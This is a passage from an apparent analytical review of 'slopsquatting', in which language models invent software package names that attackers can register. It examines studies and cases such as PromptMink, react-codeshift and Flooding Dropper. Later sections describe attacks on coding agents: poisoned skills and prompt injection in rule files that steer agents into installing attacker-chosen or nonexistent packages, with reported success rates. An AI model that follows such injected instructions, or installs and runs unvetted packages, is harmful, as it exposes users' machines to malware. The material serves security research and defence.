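Churilov suggests that tutorials, forum posts and documentation often use a module name or an informal name for a package instead of its registry name. AI companies collect much the same public text, so their models learn the same wrong name. This explanation fits huggingface-cli well, a real command that models wrongly gave as a package name. If the explanation is right, a company can't remove the problem for everyone by correcting its own model.

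The best independent evidence comes from Rust. Zheng and colleagues divided the invented crate names into two groups: names of real modules (parts of a library) that a model had mistaken for separate crates, and all other names. The average Jaccard similarity between pairs of models was about 0.44 for the module names and 0.16 for the rest. Models shared 55% of the module names with at least one other model, but only 25% of the rest.

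Churilov's explanation predicts this. Different models have a common source for a wrong name that belongs to something real, but usually not for one that a model makes up. However, the study's apparent extraction errors would have affected every model's code in the same way, which could have raised the overlap in either group. Zheng and colleagues offer a different reason for the mistake itself, that models carry over habits from Python, where code imports packages and modules in much the same way.

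#### Naming conventions stretched too far

Churilov's other explanation is that models learn how a family of packages is named and then apply the pattern too widely. The clearest case is Ember, a framework for building web applications. Ember's code imports its parts under names that look like separate npm packages in Ember's scope, but those parts are available only inside its main package. All four universal names in an organisation's scope are of this kind. The explanation is convincing for those four names, although models would make the same mistake if they had seen the import lines in documentation.

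Churilov also describes a response in which Claude Haiku 4.5 used the npm scope of OpenTelemetry, a project for monitoring software. The scope has 170 real packages. Haiku named one of them correctly, but on the previous line it named a package in the scope that doesn't exist. A model that has seen so many similar names can easily invent another.

Zheng and colleagues found a related pattern in Rust. After they set aside the module names, about a third of the cases had no hyphen where the closest real crate name had one. They infer that models use a naming style from other languages. But an invented name isn't necessarily a variant of the closest real one.

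#### Two real names merged into one

Models may also join parts of two familiar names. The security company TrendAI gave models 100 programming tasks and noticed that they sometimes combined common word parts into plausible package names, mostly when a complicated prompt asked for several new libraries. TrendAI based this on examples and did not report what share of names were formed this way.

The security company Aikido says the 2024 study found that 38% of invented names are "conflations" of two real things, 13% are typing variants and 51% are pure fabrications. But these shares add up to 102%, and the study contains no count of conflations.

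What Spracklen and colleagues measured was Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one name into another. For each of 76,489 invented Python names, they found the closest real package:

- 13.4% were one or two edits away.
- 37.9% were three to five edits away.
- 48.6% were six or more edits away, including 20.2% that were at least ten away.

They suggested that names in the middle group might share a root word or an idea with a real package, but they didn't check whether any name combined two packages. Socket, a company that scans packages for malicious code, described the 38% more accurately as having "moderate string similarity".

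Merged names would probably not even fall in the middle group. If a model joins a five-letter name and a six-letter name with a hyphen, the result has 12 characters, so it is at least six edits from either original. Unless it resembled a third package, it would count among the names least like any real one, which Aikido calls fabrications. Merging may well be common, but we can't tell from these figures how common it is.

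The distances do show that most invented Python names are not close misspellings of real ones, so an attacker could not find them just by listing likely typing errors. Rust appears to be different, since 86% of the invented names outside the module group in Zheng and colleagues' study were within five edits of a real crate. But that percentage counts every occurrence of a name, whereas the Python percentages count each name once. Stray characters left by the extraction program would also make names look like near misses.

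#### Things newer than the training data

A model can't have learned the name of a package that appeared after its training data ended, so it may guess when a user asks about a new tool. The higher hallucination rates for recent topics support this explanation, but it only covers when models invent names, not why they choose a particular name or why several models would choose the same one. To arrive at the same name, the models would still need a common source or naming pattern to follow.

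*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) counts a package as hallucinated if someone first registered it after the model's training data ended, even if it existed by the time of the test. This prevents a package that an attacker has since registered from counting as a correct answer, but it could also count a lucky guess as a hallucination.

Models trained on old data might also recommend packages that have since been deleted, as Lanyado suspected in 2023. Spracklen and colleagues checked this for Python and found 12,871 packages that had been available between 2020 and 2022 but were no longer on PyPI. Only 133 of these appeared among the invented names, making up 0.17% of them, so deleted packages explain almost none of the problem.

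#### Names from other languages

Some invented names belong to real packages in another programming language. In the 2024 study, 8.7% of the invented Python names were the names of real npm packages, and another 0.8% matched packages in eight other languages' registries. Spracklen and colleagues take the npm matches as a sign that models confuse Python with JavaScript. That may be true, but npm has so many packages that a plausible invented name could match one by chance. The study didn't estimate how many matches would occur by chance.

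Zheng and colleagues looked at Rust names outside the module group that had come up more than ten times. They judged that 38.9% clearly came from another language or from a platform such as Windows, though they had to decide what counted as a clear match. Chance is a less likely explanation for these names because they recurred most often.

The size of a registry can also affect which invented names researchers detect. Krishna and colleagues point out that a plausible name is more likely to be taken already on npm than on PyPI, which is much smaller. If a model invents a name that happens to exist, a study that checks names against the registry will count it as correct. This may be one reason Churilov found only 16 universal names on npm but 88 on PyPI.

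### Why a shared name may be useless to an attacker

Some of the shared names can't be registered. In April 2026, Churilov sent the original list to PyPI's security team and Socket and asked which names an outsider could register.

Socket reviewed the 18 npm names and ruled out six. Four were in Ember's scope, where only Ember can publish. One belonged to an existing package, and one was a placeholder that npm had created for security reasons. Churilov removed these last two after later checks, which left 16 npm names, made up of Ember's four and the 12 that Socket considered registrable.

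Five of those 12 are one edit away from a registered package, so either npm's rule against lookalike names doesn't cover them or Socket didn't account for the rule in its review.

PyPI's security team reported that outsiders could register 41 of the PyPI names. PyPI's list of prohibited names ruled out some of the others, as did its rules for treating different spellings as the same name. For example, PyPI ignores capitalization and treats hyphens, underscores and dots as the same character. The 41 names and Socket's 12 make up the total of 53 registrable names given in earlier versions of the paper and in the OpenSSF abstract.

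That total no longer applies, because Churilov has since removed 33 names from the PyPI part of the list and the security team didn't say which 41 names it meant. Some of the removed names may be among the 41, since a stranger can sometimes register the import name of a real package. If the team reviewed all 121 PyPI names, between 8 and 41 of the remaining 88 were registrable in the spring of 2026. Churilov has asked PyPI for the 41 names and gives no new estimate without them.

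## Have attackers used invented package names?

Attackers have probably used invented package names, but nobody has publicly documented an attack from start to finish. In 2026, someone put malware on npm under a name that a language model had already invented, although there is no public evidence that anyone installed it because the name appeared in a model's output. The larger campaigns that journalists have called slopsquatting have much weaker links to anything a model produced.

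### What a confirmed case would need

A confirmed case would need evidence of four things:

- A model produced the name.
- The name was unregistered at the time.
- Someone then registered it and put malicious code in the package.
- Victims reached the package through a model.

The dates matter because coding agents can search the web. If an agent recommends a name that an attacker has already registered, it may have found the package online rather than invented the name. The best evidence that a model invented the name would be a saved answer from the model, dated before the registration.

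The fourth condition is the hardest to show, because package managers don't record why someone installed a package. *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researcher Alon Hertz registered unclaimed names that companies had published in documentation for AI agents. Hertz's harmless packages logged which program started each installation, and the logs pointed to coding agents such as Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The experiment didn't test hallucination, because the names came from the companies' documents, but the same method could help show how a victim came to install a slopsquatted package.

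None of the reported cases meets all four conditions:

| Case | Model produced the name | Unregistered at the time | Registered with malware | Victims came through a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An npm name from Churilov's tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No evidence |
| unused-imports | Reported, but not documented | No evidence | Yes | No evidence |
| PhantomRaven | Reported, but not documented | No evidence | Yes, but the motive is disputed | No evidence |
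| Flooding Dropper | No evidence | No evidence | Yes | No evidence |
| events-channel | Suggested, but not documented | No evidence | Yes | Possible |
| Softjourn | Yes, according to press reports | No evidence | Reported, but not documented | Nearly, but the engineer stopped |
| PromptMink | Yes, but the package was real | No | Yes | Apparently |

The table leaves out huggingface-cli and react-codeshift because researchers registered both names and the packages were harmless.

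### What happened to 2,282 invented names

The most systematic evidence comes from Churilov, who checked in November 2026 whether anyone had registered the 2,282 names that five models had invented in April. Churilov found that 25 of them (1.1%) were registered, 22 on PyPI and three on npm.

A leak turned this check into an experiment. On April 29, Churilov privately sent the universal set, the names that all five models had invented, to PyPI's security team and Socket. The next day, Churilov accidentally added the full list to the study's public code repository, and an open research archive stored a copy. Churilov noticed the mistake in July but didn't finish removing the list until November 7, and someone else's copy is still public.

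If attackers look for published lists of invented names, they should have registered more of the published names than of similar unpublished ones. Churilov fixed the groups and the main statistical test before looking up any names. The published group was the 104 names now in the universal set, 13 of which had also appeared in earlier versions of the paper. The main comparison group was 128 unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. Because frequency and length might also affect whether someone registers a name, Churilov compared only names that were similar in both, which left 87 published and 101 unpublished names.

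In the main comparison, none of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished names. A difference this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). Among all the names, the registration rates were almost identical, at 1.0% of published names (one of 104) and 1.1% of unpublished names (24 of 2,178). The main comparison left out the one registered published name because the comparison group had no similar name.

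Churilov concludes that publishing the names had no detectable effect on whether they were registered. But so few names were registered that the study could reliably have detected only a very large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. Churilov also reports that the 95% confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but this limit depends on just two registrations in the comparison group. When the comparison includes all the unpublished names, the interval extends to 4.2 points, so publication could have made registration almost five times as likely.

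Two other factors could have hidden an effect. Few people may have seen the list, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads. Also, based on reviews by PyPI's security team and Socket, strangers could probably have registered at most 53 of the 104 published names. The unpublished names may have had the same problem, but nobody has checked.

The experiment also doesn't show whether attackers prefer names that models invent. Developers often register plausible names for ordinary reasons, and Churilov had no comparison group of plausible names that the models never produced, so 1% in six months may be normal.

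#### What the 25 packages contained

Churilov relied mostly on the registries' records and did not inspect the files in 22 of the 25 packages. One of the other three is an empty package that its publisher describes as a name reservation. Someone registered another under a name that Churilov had printed in the second version of the paper. Churilov downloaded that package without running it and found no code inside.

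The third did contain malware. npm had replaced the package with a placeholder, and OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, lists the malware in a record dated after the April tests. This is the best-documented case so far, because a dated model answer shows that the name came before the malware. The name was not on the leaked list, so the attacker must have found it some other way, perhaps by querying a model or by thinking of it themselves. Churilov's data can't show whether anyone installed the package.

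### Names with a history of malware

At least 23 of the names that Churilov's models suggested in April had once belonged to malicious packages. Thirteen were on npm, which had already replaced the packages with placeholders. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages are gone and the malware records date from before 2026.

Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting, because models keep suggesting them after the registries have removed the malware. But a placeholder prevents anyone else from taking the name, so the 13 npm names are safe as long as npm keeps the placeholders. The ten PyPI names are dangerous only if PyPI would let a stranger register them again.

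These names might come from earlier slopsquatting, if older models invented them before the attackers registered them. But the attackers may have been ordinary typosquatters who happened to choose names that models also produce by mistake. The models could also have learned the names from web pages about the malicious packages. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need answers that models gave before the packages appeared. Spracklen and colleagues collected more than 200,000 invented names in 2024, which might settle the question for some of the newer packages.

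*Slopsquatting Attacks*, by the security company Xygeni, reports that models invented the name of the malicious npm package `unused-imports` in place of `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, a real add-on for the code-checking tool ESLint. The package still had about 233 downloads a week in early 2026, after npm had blocked it. Xygeni takes this as a sign that a slopsquatting attack can keep drawing victims after a registry has flagged it. But npm replaced the package with a harmless placeholder, and automated systems may account for many of the downloads. People can also make this mistake without a model, because ESLint lets developers leave out the `eslint-plugin-` prefix in their settings and call the add-on `unused-imports`.

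### Flooding Dropper

In August 2026, an attacker published more than 700 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours. The packages downloaded further malware. Loupia described this campaign as exploiting AI hallucinations. Some security companies call the campaign Flooding Dropper, while The Hacker News (2026) calls the downloader WEL1DROPPER. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) lists 789 packages, and Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counts 846 "software components".

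The link to slopsquatting seems to come from a single report, *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, by OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious packages. The title states the link as a fact, but in the text the group writes only that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". The rest of the report analyses the malware and the servers behind it. It gives no example of a model producing any of the names and describes no attempt to find one.

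The Hacker News then repeated the cautious sentence, attributing it to Paul McCarty of OpenSourceMalware. ThaiCERT instead called the campaign typosquatting in *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware and Stealing Data* (2026), and said the attacker had chosen names resembling those of popular packages.

Sonatype offers a simpler explanation. The attacker seems to have automated the creation of accounts and packages, and built many of the names by combining recurring terms, such as "bnpl" ("buy now, pay later"), with other words. Sonatype's report doesn't mention language models or hallucination.

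Some details fit dependency confusion better than slopsquatting. Many of the packages had version numbers beginning with 35, which is odd for new software but useful to an attacker who wants a public package to outrank a company's private one. One of Sonatype's examples contains "dolyame", the name of a Russian service for paying in instalments, and OpenSourceMalware found web addresses of Russian financial companies inside the malware. OpenSourceMalware also suspects a link to Moika, an earlier campaign that targeted particular organisations' names on npm. Neither company concludes that Flooding Dropper was dependency confusion, and the attacker may have used several methods.

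Researchers could test the slopsquatting explanation by comparing the campaign's names with large collections of model output. Churilov's study is a rough version of this test, because it covers the months before and after the campaign. Of the 536 npm names that the five models invented, only one is known to have later contained malware. If the attacker had taken nearly 800 names from common model mistakes, we might expect more matches. This is weak evidence against slopsquatting, because Churilov's prompts may have included few questions about payment software.

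### Events Channel

A June 2026 episode of an online show by OpenSourceMalware (2026) presented a malicious npm package called events-channel as an example of slopsquatting, although co-host Jenn Gile had earlier in the episode called it "a confirmed typosquatted package". Gile said the package had been downloaded 168,000 times in total.

McCarty, the other host, explained the slopsquatting theory, in which a model invents the name and writes it into a project's list of packages, where nobody notices it. McCarty had found events-channel in several homemade MCP servers, which are programs that connect AI models to outside tools. The theory is plausible because people often write such programs with a model's help. But McCarty didn't present a model's answer containing the name, and didn't know how the package had ended up in the MCP servers.

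The name also has other possible origins. An old, little-used package has almost the same name, without the "s". According to a list of malicious packages by ShieldedStack (2026), events-channel imitates `events`, a popular Node.js module. ShieldedStack also reports that the attacker created an account in April 2026 and took 28 minutes to forge a development history going back to 2011, to make the project look well established. This disguise would help fool anyone who checked the package, whether or not the name came from a model.

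Other attackers have imitated `events`. OSV's *MAL-2026-5528* (2026) describes a malicious package whose name and description impersonate it. OSV's *MAL-2026-4555* (2026) calls a package a typosquat and reports that its malware tampers with a file called `events.js`. Adding a word to a popular package's name is an obvious trick that doesn't require a model.

Dates could help show where the name came from. If an MCP server referred to events-channel before the attacker registered it, the server's author can't have found the name on npm. That would make a model's mistake a more likely explanation, although the author could also have got the old package's name wrong.

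### The near-miss at Softjourn

Press reports in August 2026 described an engineer at the software company Softjourn who almost installed malware that a coding agent had recommended. Churchill (2026) retells the story in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*. Softjourn requires staff to manually check any package an AI model suggests. The engineer looked up the project's source code on GitHub, saw that the repository was only a few days old and that the package had almost no downloads, and did not install it.

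In this case, unlike the others, someone knew that the name had come from an agent. But Churchill's account doesn't name the package or the model, or analyze the malicious code, so outsiders can't check whether the package was malicious or whether a model had given the name before the attacker registered it.

The repository's age doesn't show whether the agent invented the name. A package that is a few days old is too new to be in a model's training data, but the agent may have either invented a name that an attacker had predicted or found the attacker's package by searching the web. Churchill says that the agent invented the name, but gives no evidence that would rule out a search.

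### PromptMink and real packages that models recommend

An attacker can also publish a real package and try to get models to recommend it. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes one such campaign, which the security company ReversingLabs named PromptMink. ReversingLabs found more than 300 versions of 60 malicious or bait packages, published over seven months beginning in September 2025.

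The attackers used two layers of packages. The first layer, the bait, offered working functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code, but it listed packages from the second layer as dependencies, and these stole passwords and other secrets. When npm removed one of the malicious packages in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and updated the bait to use it. The bait packages could keep building a reputation while the attackers replaced the malicious ones.

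Pezo suspects that the real targets may have been coding agents, because the attackers published so many packages and wrote documentation praising how well each one worked. An attacker can also test such documentation on a model in advance, which is harder to do with human victims. ReversingLabs traced two uses of the bait packages. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, wrote that one of them had a function it needed. In February, a change to an automated cryptocurrency trading project added the same package, and the project's records list Claude Opus as a co-author of that change. This is good evidence that an agent helped add the package, but not proof that the agent chose it, since a person could have asked for it by name.

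ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. It cites the attackers' focus on cryptocurrency, their hosting service and server addresses, and their persistence over many months. The security company Panther found that PromptMink overlaps with other North Korean campaigns and counted nine new packages in the first eight days of May 2026.

The attackers behind PromptMink chose the package names themselves and tried to make them attractive to models, whereas a slopsquatter registers a name that a model has already invented. 張 presents PromptMink as a case of governments taking up slopsquatting, but it would work just as well on a model that never invented a package name. PromptMink does show that capable attackers are interested in what models recommend, which makes it more likely that some have also tried slopsquatting.

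### Why it is hard to say who registered a name, and why

Many packages listed as malicious come from security researchers. Some companies pay rewards, called bug bounties, to people who find flaws in their systems, and researchers sometimes publish test packages to see whether a company will install them by mistake. In OpenSourceMalware's June episode, McCarty estimated that such researchers were directly or indirectly responsible for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV in late 2024 and early 2025. Ethical researchers collect only minor details, such as the computer's name, but databases still list their packages as malicious because nobody should install them.

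Security companies can disagree even about large campaigns. Particle.news' *‘PhantomRaven’ Campaign Exploits npm With 126 Credential-Stealing Packages* covers a 2025 report by Koi Security, which found more than 86,000 downloads and said the attackers relied on slopsquatting. McCarty believes the packages came from a well-known bug-bounty researcher, and that Koi was wrong to treat them as the work of a highly advanced group. He couldn't decide whether the person behind another campaign, Moika, was a researcher or a criminal posing as one. The campaign's nearly 300 packages had several features of bug-bounty research, and one mentioned bug bounties, but some stole passwords.

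Download counts don't help much, since they include scanners and mirrors and don't show where people got the name.

A match between an attacker's package name and one a model invented can also be a coincidence. More than half of the names in Churilov's universal set are one edit away from the name of a registered package. A typosquatter trying slight misspellings of real package names could register one of these without using a language model. For these reasons, Churilov does not infer intent from any of the 25 registrations.

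### Is the threat overstated?

Some people in the industry see slopsquatting as a small change to an old problem. Dustin Kirkland of the security company Chainguard calls it "kind of a modern twist on typosquatting" in ITPro's *‘Slopsquatting’ is a new risk for vibe coding developers*.

Attackers also have more effective methods. If they take over the account of someone who maintains a popular package, they can reach its existing users at once. According to OpenSourceMalware, such takeovers made up 60% to 65% of the new records in its database during one week in May 2026. In June, attackers compromised 32 packages from the software company Red Hat, which together had about 80,000 downloads a week. A slopsquatter starts with no users and has to wait for a model to repeat the invented name to someone who will install the package. On this view, slopsquatting has attracted attention because the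 idea is striking, even though no victim has been confirmed in three years of warnings.

The usual reply is that victims rarely know where a package name came from. McCarty points out that a model often adds the name to a project's list of packages without anyone looking at it. Someone who later finds the malware will see only a bad package on the list, and may assume that a colleague mistyped the name. These attacks can also go unnoticed for longer than takeovers of popular packages, because an invented package has no rightful owner to complain. The events-channel package was still on npm about ten days after McCarty reported it.

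This explains why nobody has confirmed a victim, but not why so few attempts are documented. Researchers can find attempts without reports from victims, by checking whether someone has registered an invented name and put malware in the package. Churilov checked 2,282 names and found one such case. The true number could be as high as 23, because Churilov didn't inspect the files in 22 of the registered packages. Even 23 would be only 1% of the names, but an attacker may need only one name that models often repeat.

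## What changes when a coding agent installs packages itself?

A slopsquatter who has registered an invented name still needs someone to install the package. In Lanyado's experiments and the near-miss at Softjourn, a person read the name before anything ran. A coding agent can choose, install and run a package without anyone reading its name. It can also look the name up first, which a model without tools can't do. Agents seem to invent package names less often than models without tools, but the checks that catch a nonexistent package reveal little about whether an existing one is malicious.

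### From copying a command to delegating it

| Step | Developer who copies a model's command | Coding agent working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a package | Reads the name in the model's answer | Writes the name into a command or a project's list of packages |
| Before installing | May look up the package's author, age and source code | May search the web or read the registry |
| If the install fails | Sees the error and learns that the name is wrong | Reads the error, then searches, tries another name or does without the package |
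| If the install succeeds | Runs the program, perhaps after reading the code | Usually runs the program at once and carries on if it works |
| Afterwards | May remember where the name came from | Leaves the name in the project's files |

A developer in a hurry may skip every human check in this table, but people can use knowledge that a package manager doesn't use. The engineer at Softjourn, for example, distrusted a project because it was so new. Another developer might know that colleagues use a different package. When an agent works alone, nobody applies this knowledge unless someone has built it into the agent's tools or instructions.

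Many people use an agent that asks permission before it runs a command, a setup that falls between the two columns. The package name appears on the screen, but the user only has to approve a command the agent has already written.

Agents run their own checks. *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 study by Park for the security company Trend Micro, describes Anthropic's Claude Code searching the web while it worked on a task. OpenAI's Codex CLI can run the code it has written and use failed imports to find packages that don't exist. A failed install gives an agent the same information.

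When an install fails, the agent might search for the correct name or guess again. If it keeps guessing until a command succeeds, it will end up with a registered package, which may not be the right one.

Error messages can also lead models to invent package names. Park asked Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web, to write a simple web application. The code crashed because a module was missing, and ChatGPT recommended installing a package that did not exist. Park ran the install command by hand, and it failed. An agent with access to the command line could have made the same mistake and run the command itself.

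### How react-codeshift reached 237 repositories

An agent may install an invented package name that it found in a skill file rather than made up itself. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, traces the npm name react-codeshift from a single mistake to 237 code repositories.

Nobody had published a package called react-codeshift. The name combines the names of two real tools for codemods, which are programs that rewrite source code, for instance to suit a new version of a library. Facebook's jscodeshift runs codemods of any kind, and react-codemod is a collection of codemods for React, a library for building web pages.

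On October 17, 2025, someone added 47 skills to a public GitHub repository in one batch. According to Eriksen, a language model had written them and there was no sign of human review. At least two of the skills contained instructions for agents to run react-codeshift, along with file paths that looked like those of real codemods.

Other people then copied the skills. About 100 of the repositories were forks, which are copies of a whole repository, with the file still in its original place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. None of the 237 repositories was prominent. Eriksen traced all of them to the original batch, so the figure measures how widely one mistake spread, not how often models make it. It also doesn't show how many agents used the skills, since anyone who forks a repository gets every file in it.

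The skills called react-codeshift through npx, a tool that fetches and runs an npm package in one command. If the program is already on the machine, npx runs that copy. Otherwise it looks for a package of that name on npm, asks the user to confirm, then downloads and runs it. An ordinary install gives a developer at least some time to notice a mistake before importing the package, but npx runs the package right after downloading it. Blocking install scripts, as npm now does for dependencies, doesn't help, because npx runs the package itself.

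The confirmation request shows the package's name and version, but not who published it or when. Eriksen writes that agents accept the request, as most people would.

Eriksen claimed the name react-codeshift on January 14, 2026, by publishing an empty package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the following days. Eriksen attributes the first day's downloads to mirrors and security scanners, which usually fetch a new package 60 to 100 times and then stop. He takes the other 12 as proof that agents were following the skills.

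That is a reasonable guess, but a person could have copied the command from a skill file, or a scanner could have reached the package late. An empty package has no code to record which program started it. The case shows that an invented name can spread through files that agents treat as instructions, but it doesn't show that an agent tried to run the package.

### Unclaimed names that people wrote down

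People also publish commands for packages that don't exist. In July 2025, Eriksen followed the documentation of MikroORM, a database tool, and ran `npx mikro-orm-esm`. The command failed because nobody had registered the name. In *npx Confusion*, he describes a search for similar cases in the documentation and scripts of every package on npm. He registered 14 unclaimed names that month and 128 by January 2026.

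The 128 packages had 121,539 downloads in seven months. Three names accounted for 79% of them:

- openapi-generator-cli had 48,356 downloads. The real package has the same name, but inside an organisation's scope.
- cucumber-js had 32,110. The real package is `@cucumber/cucumber`.
- depcruise had 15,637. The real package is `dependency-cruiser`.

Some of the published commands probably worked for the people who wrote them. A package can install a command with a different name from its own, as with huggingface-cli. If a developer has already installed the real package, npx finds the command on the machine and doesn't contact the registry. On a machine without that package, npx searches the registry for a package with the command's name, which anyone could have registered.

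Scanners can't explain most of these downloads. At 60 to 100 scanner downloads per new package, the 128 packages would have received at most 12,800, about a tenth of the total, though packages with several versions would have received more. But scanners may explain the peak of 4,236 downloads on January 16, which Eriksen presents as part of a steady rise. He registered 114 of the names that month, enough to produce 6,840 to 11,400 scanner downloads. His estimate that an attacker could have compromised about 4,000 machines a week is also doubtful, because one build server can download the same package many times.

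openapi-generator-cli, which appeared in commands that people wrote, had 3,994 downloads in one week, while react-codeshift, which a model invented, had 12 in the five days after its first day. On this evidence, the commands people wrote led to far more installations than the model's invention did. An agent that reads documentation picks up these errors, however well it remembers package names.

Alon Hertz's experiment logged what started each installation, so it gives better evidence that agents act on such commands. Some websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which the web archive Common Crawl describes as a small map of the site for language models. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that a search of 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, technology companies and other large firms found 8,265 of these files. It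 says 120 of the files pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered.

The 120 files contained 227 install commands, according to Heaton. After Hertz registered some of the names, the first installation came from a Fortune 500 company in under an hour, and dozens more followed. Besides Claude and Codex, the logs included Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. Eriksen had no such logs, but even these don't show whether a person had approved the command, or whether the agent had found it in llms.txt or somewhere else.

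### Do agents invent fewer names?

Park's study is still one of the few to compare plain models with agents. Its 100 programming tasks are the ones TrendAI used to study merged names. A language model wrote the tasks, and each was to build a small Python web application using several very recent packages. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from 2024 and the first half of 2025, attempted every task. They included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

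The plain models invented no names in most answers, but two to four in some answers to harder tasks. Park then tried the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. Park gave Cursor three extra tools for looking up current documentation, searching the web and helping to break a task into steps. Claude Code and Codex invented roughly half as many names as the plain models, and Cursor invented the fewest.

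These results are weaker than they sound. Park had to run the agents by hand, so tested them only on the ten tasks where the plain models had invented the most names. Some of those bad results were probably due to chance, so the plain models might also have done better on a second attempt. Cursor also chose its own model for each task, so its lead may have come from the model it picked rather than from the extra tools. Park says the tools checked each package against a live index, but none of the three was a registry lookup, and Park also reports that Cursor used names without checking that they were on PyPI.

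Many of the names also came from the tasks rather than from the agents. The study's appendix prints five of the agents' answers, which contain 11 package names that were missing from PyPI. Eight of these were already in the tasks, put there by the model that wrote them. In one case Codex accepted four of them. The agents had failed to question a false request, rather than made up a name. Park's method also relied on import lines, and one of the study's examples of an invented name is the import name of a real library.

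A newer test supports the same conclusion. In *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026), Hsu, Yu and colleagues gave programming tasks to Claude Code and two open-source agents, OpenCode and OpenHands. With an ordinary skill loaded, Claude Code ran an install command for a nonexistent package in 3.3% of cases, and OpenCode and OpenHands each did so in 1.1%. The agents put invented names in their output in 1.1% to 2.0% of cases.

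The paper doesn't name the model behind the agents in this test, but its default model is Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open model from Alibaba. Without an agent's tools, that model invented a name in 3.5% of responses to one set of questions. If the agents used the same model and questions, working as an agent reduced the rate by two-fifths to two-thirds. That reduction would be consistent with Park's estimate, although Qwen2.5-Coder is much weaker than the models that most commercial agents now use.

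Looking up a package name can make a much larger difference. In *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting*, Rubino asked ten models for the command to install each of 30 nonexistent packages, saying a teammate had recommended it. Without tools, the models gave a command for between 0% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 87% (Qwen2.5-Coder 7B) of the packages. With a tool that checked the registry, they gave only two commands in 299 attempts, each from a different model.

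Rubino's post promotes the tool it tests, and the models only wrote commands, despite the word "installed" in the title. The three models that ran locally didn't use the tool, so Rubino pasted its results into their instructions. Still, the difference is too large to dismiss, and most of the models evidently used the information when they had it. In the two exceptions, a model wrote the command even though the tool had reported that the package wasn't registered.

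Hsu and colleagues found that existence checks barely helped when they used a skill designed to make the model invent more package names. This is puzzling, because a check that refuses unregistered names should stop all of them. The model may have been free to ignore the check, or the test may have counted names that the model wrote before the check took effect. Only a list of approved packages brought the rate of invented names to zero.

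### Skills that change what an agent installs

A skill can also be malicious. Two papers from May 2026 tested whether someone who controls a skill can influence which packages a model uses, even when the user makes an ordinary request.

In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested skills meant to steer a model towards one package. Across five small and medium-sized open models and four sets of programming tasks, the chosen package appeared in 21% to 100% of the results. The largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, was the easiest to steer, so programming ability did not protect it. Most of the scanners they tried missed the skills or rated them low risk.

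This attack removes much of the uncertainty from slopsquatting because the attacker chooses the package name and doesn't have to predict what a model will invent. People still have to load the skill, but the react-codeshift case shows that they do copy skills without checking them. Liu and colleagues examined the code that the models wrote and did not test commercial agents or follow an attack through to a compromised machine. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has since reported high success rates for a similar attack on eight agent systems and 13 models.

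Hsu and colleagues studied skills that made models invent more package names, even though the skills named no packages and their instructions looked harmless. With the most effective version, the three agents ran install commands for nonexistent packages in 60% to 91% of cases, compared with 1% to 3% with the ordinary skill. GPT-5, tested without an agent's tools, invented names in 29% of its responses, up from 1.3%.

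A less conspicuous version still led the agents to run such commands in 28% to 43% of cases. Ten computer science students rated it almost as innocent as the ordinary skill, and all ten said they would use it. The group was small, but its responses suggest that reading a skill before loading it may not be enough.

The attacker still has to register the names that the models invent. The altered skills made that easier because the model repeated the same names more often. Someone could also write a skill like this by accident, since its instructions don't need to mention packages that don't exist.

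### Whether agents raise or lower the risk

While an invented name remains unregistered, an agent that runs its own commands is better than a model that only writes them, because the install fails and the agent has a chance to correct the name before it reaches anyone else. The react-codeshift skills spread, apparently because nobody had run the commands in them. An agent that tested each command before saving the file would have found the mistake in October 2025.

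Once an attacker owns the name, the same checks work in the attacker's favour. The registry lists the package, the install succeeds and the import line works. Park warns that a successful lookup on PyPI can therefore give a false sense of security. If the package also does what the agent wanted, as the bait packages in the PromptMink campaign did, the agent's tests will pass too. If it doesn't, the agent may remove it and try something else, but the attacker's code will already have run.

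An agent could still notice that a package is only days old or has an unknown publisher, but only if it checks more than whether the package exists.

Agents also install packages more often than a person could. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a month and try to install an invented name in 1% of them, roughly the lower rate that Hsu and colleagues measured. They would make 100 such attempts a month, perhaps with nobody watching. Almost all would fail harmlessly today, since Churilov found known malware under only one of 2,282 invented names. But an attacker who registers a commonly repeated name would need only one agent to install it.

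Agents therefore probably reduce the number of invented names per task but make a malicious package more likely to run if its name comes up. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Park and Hsu and colleagues counted names that didn't exist, so their results can't show how often an agent would reject a package that an attacker had registered. To find out, researchers could repeat Lanyado's experiment by registering harmless packages under invented names, then giving the same tasks to agents and to developers who use a chatbot.

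## Can attackers exploit invented repository and skill names?

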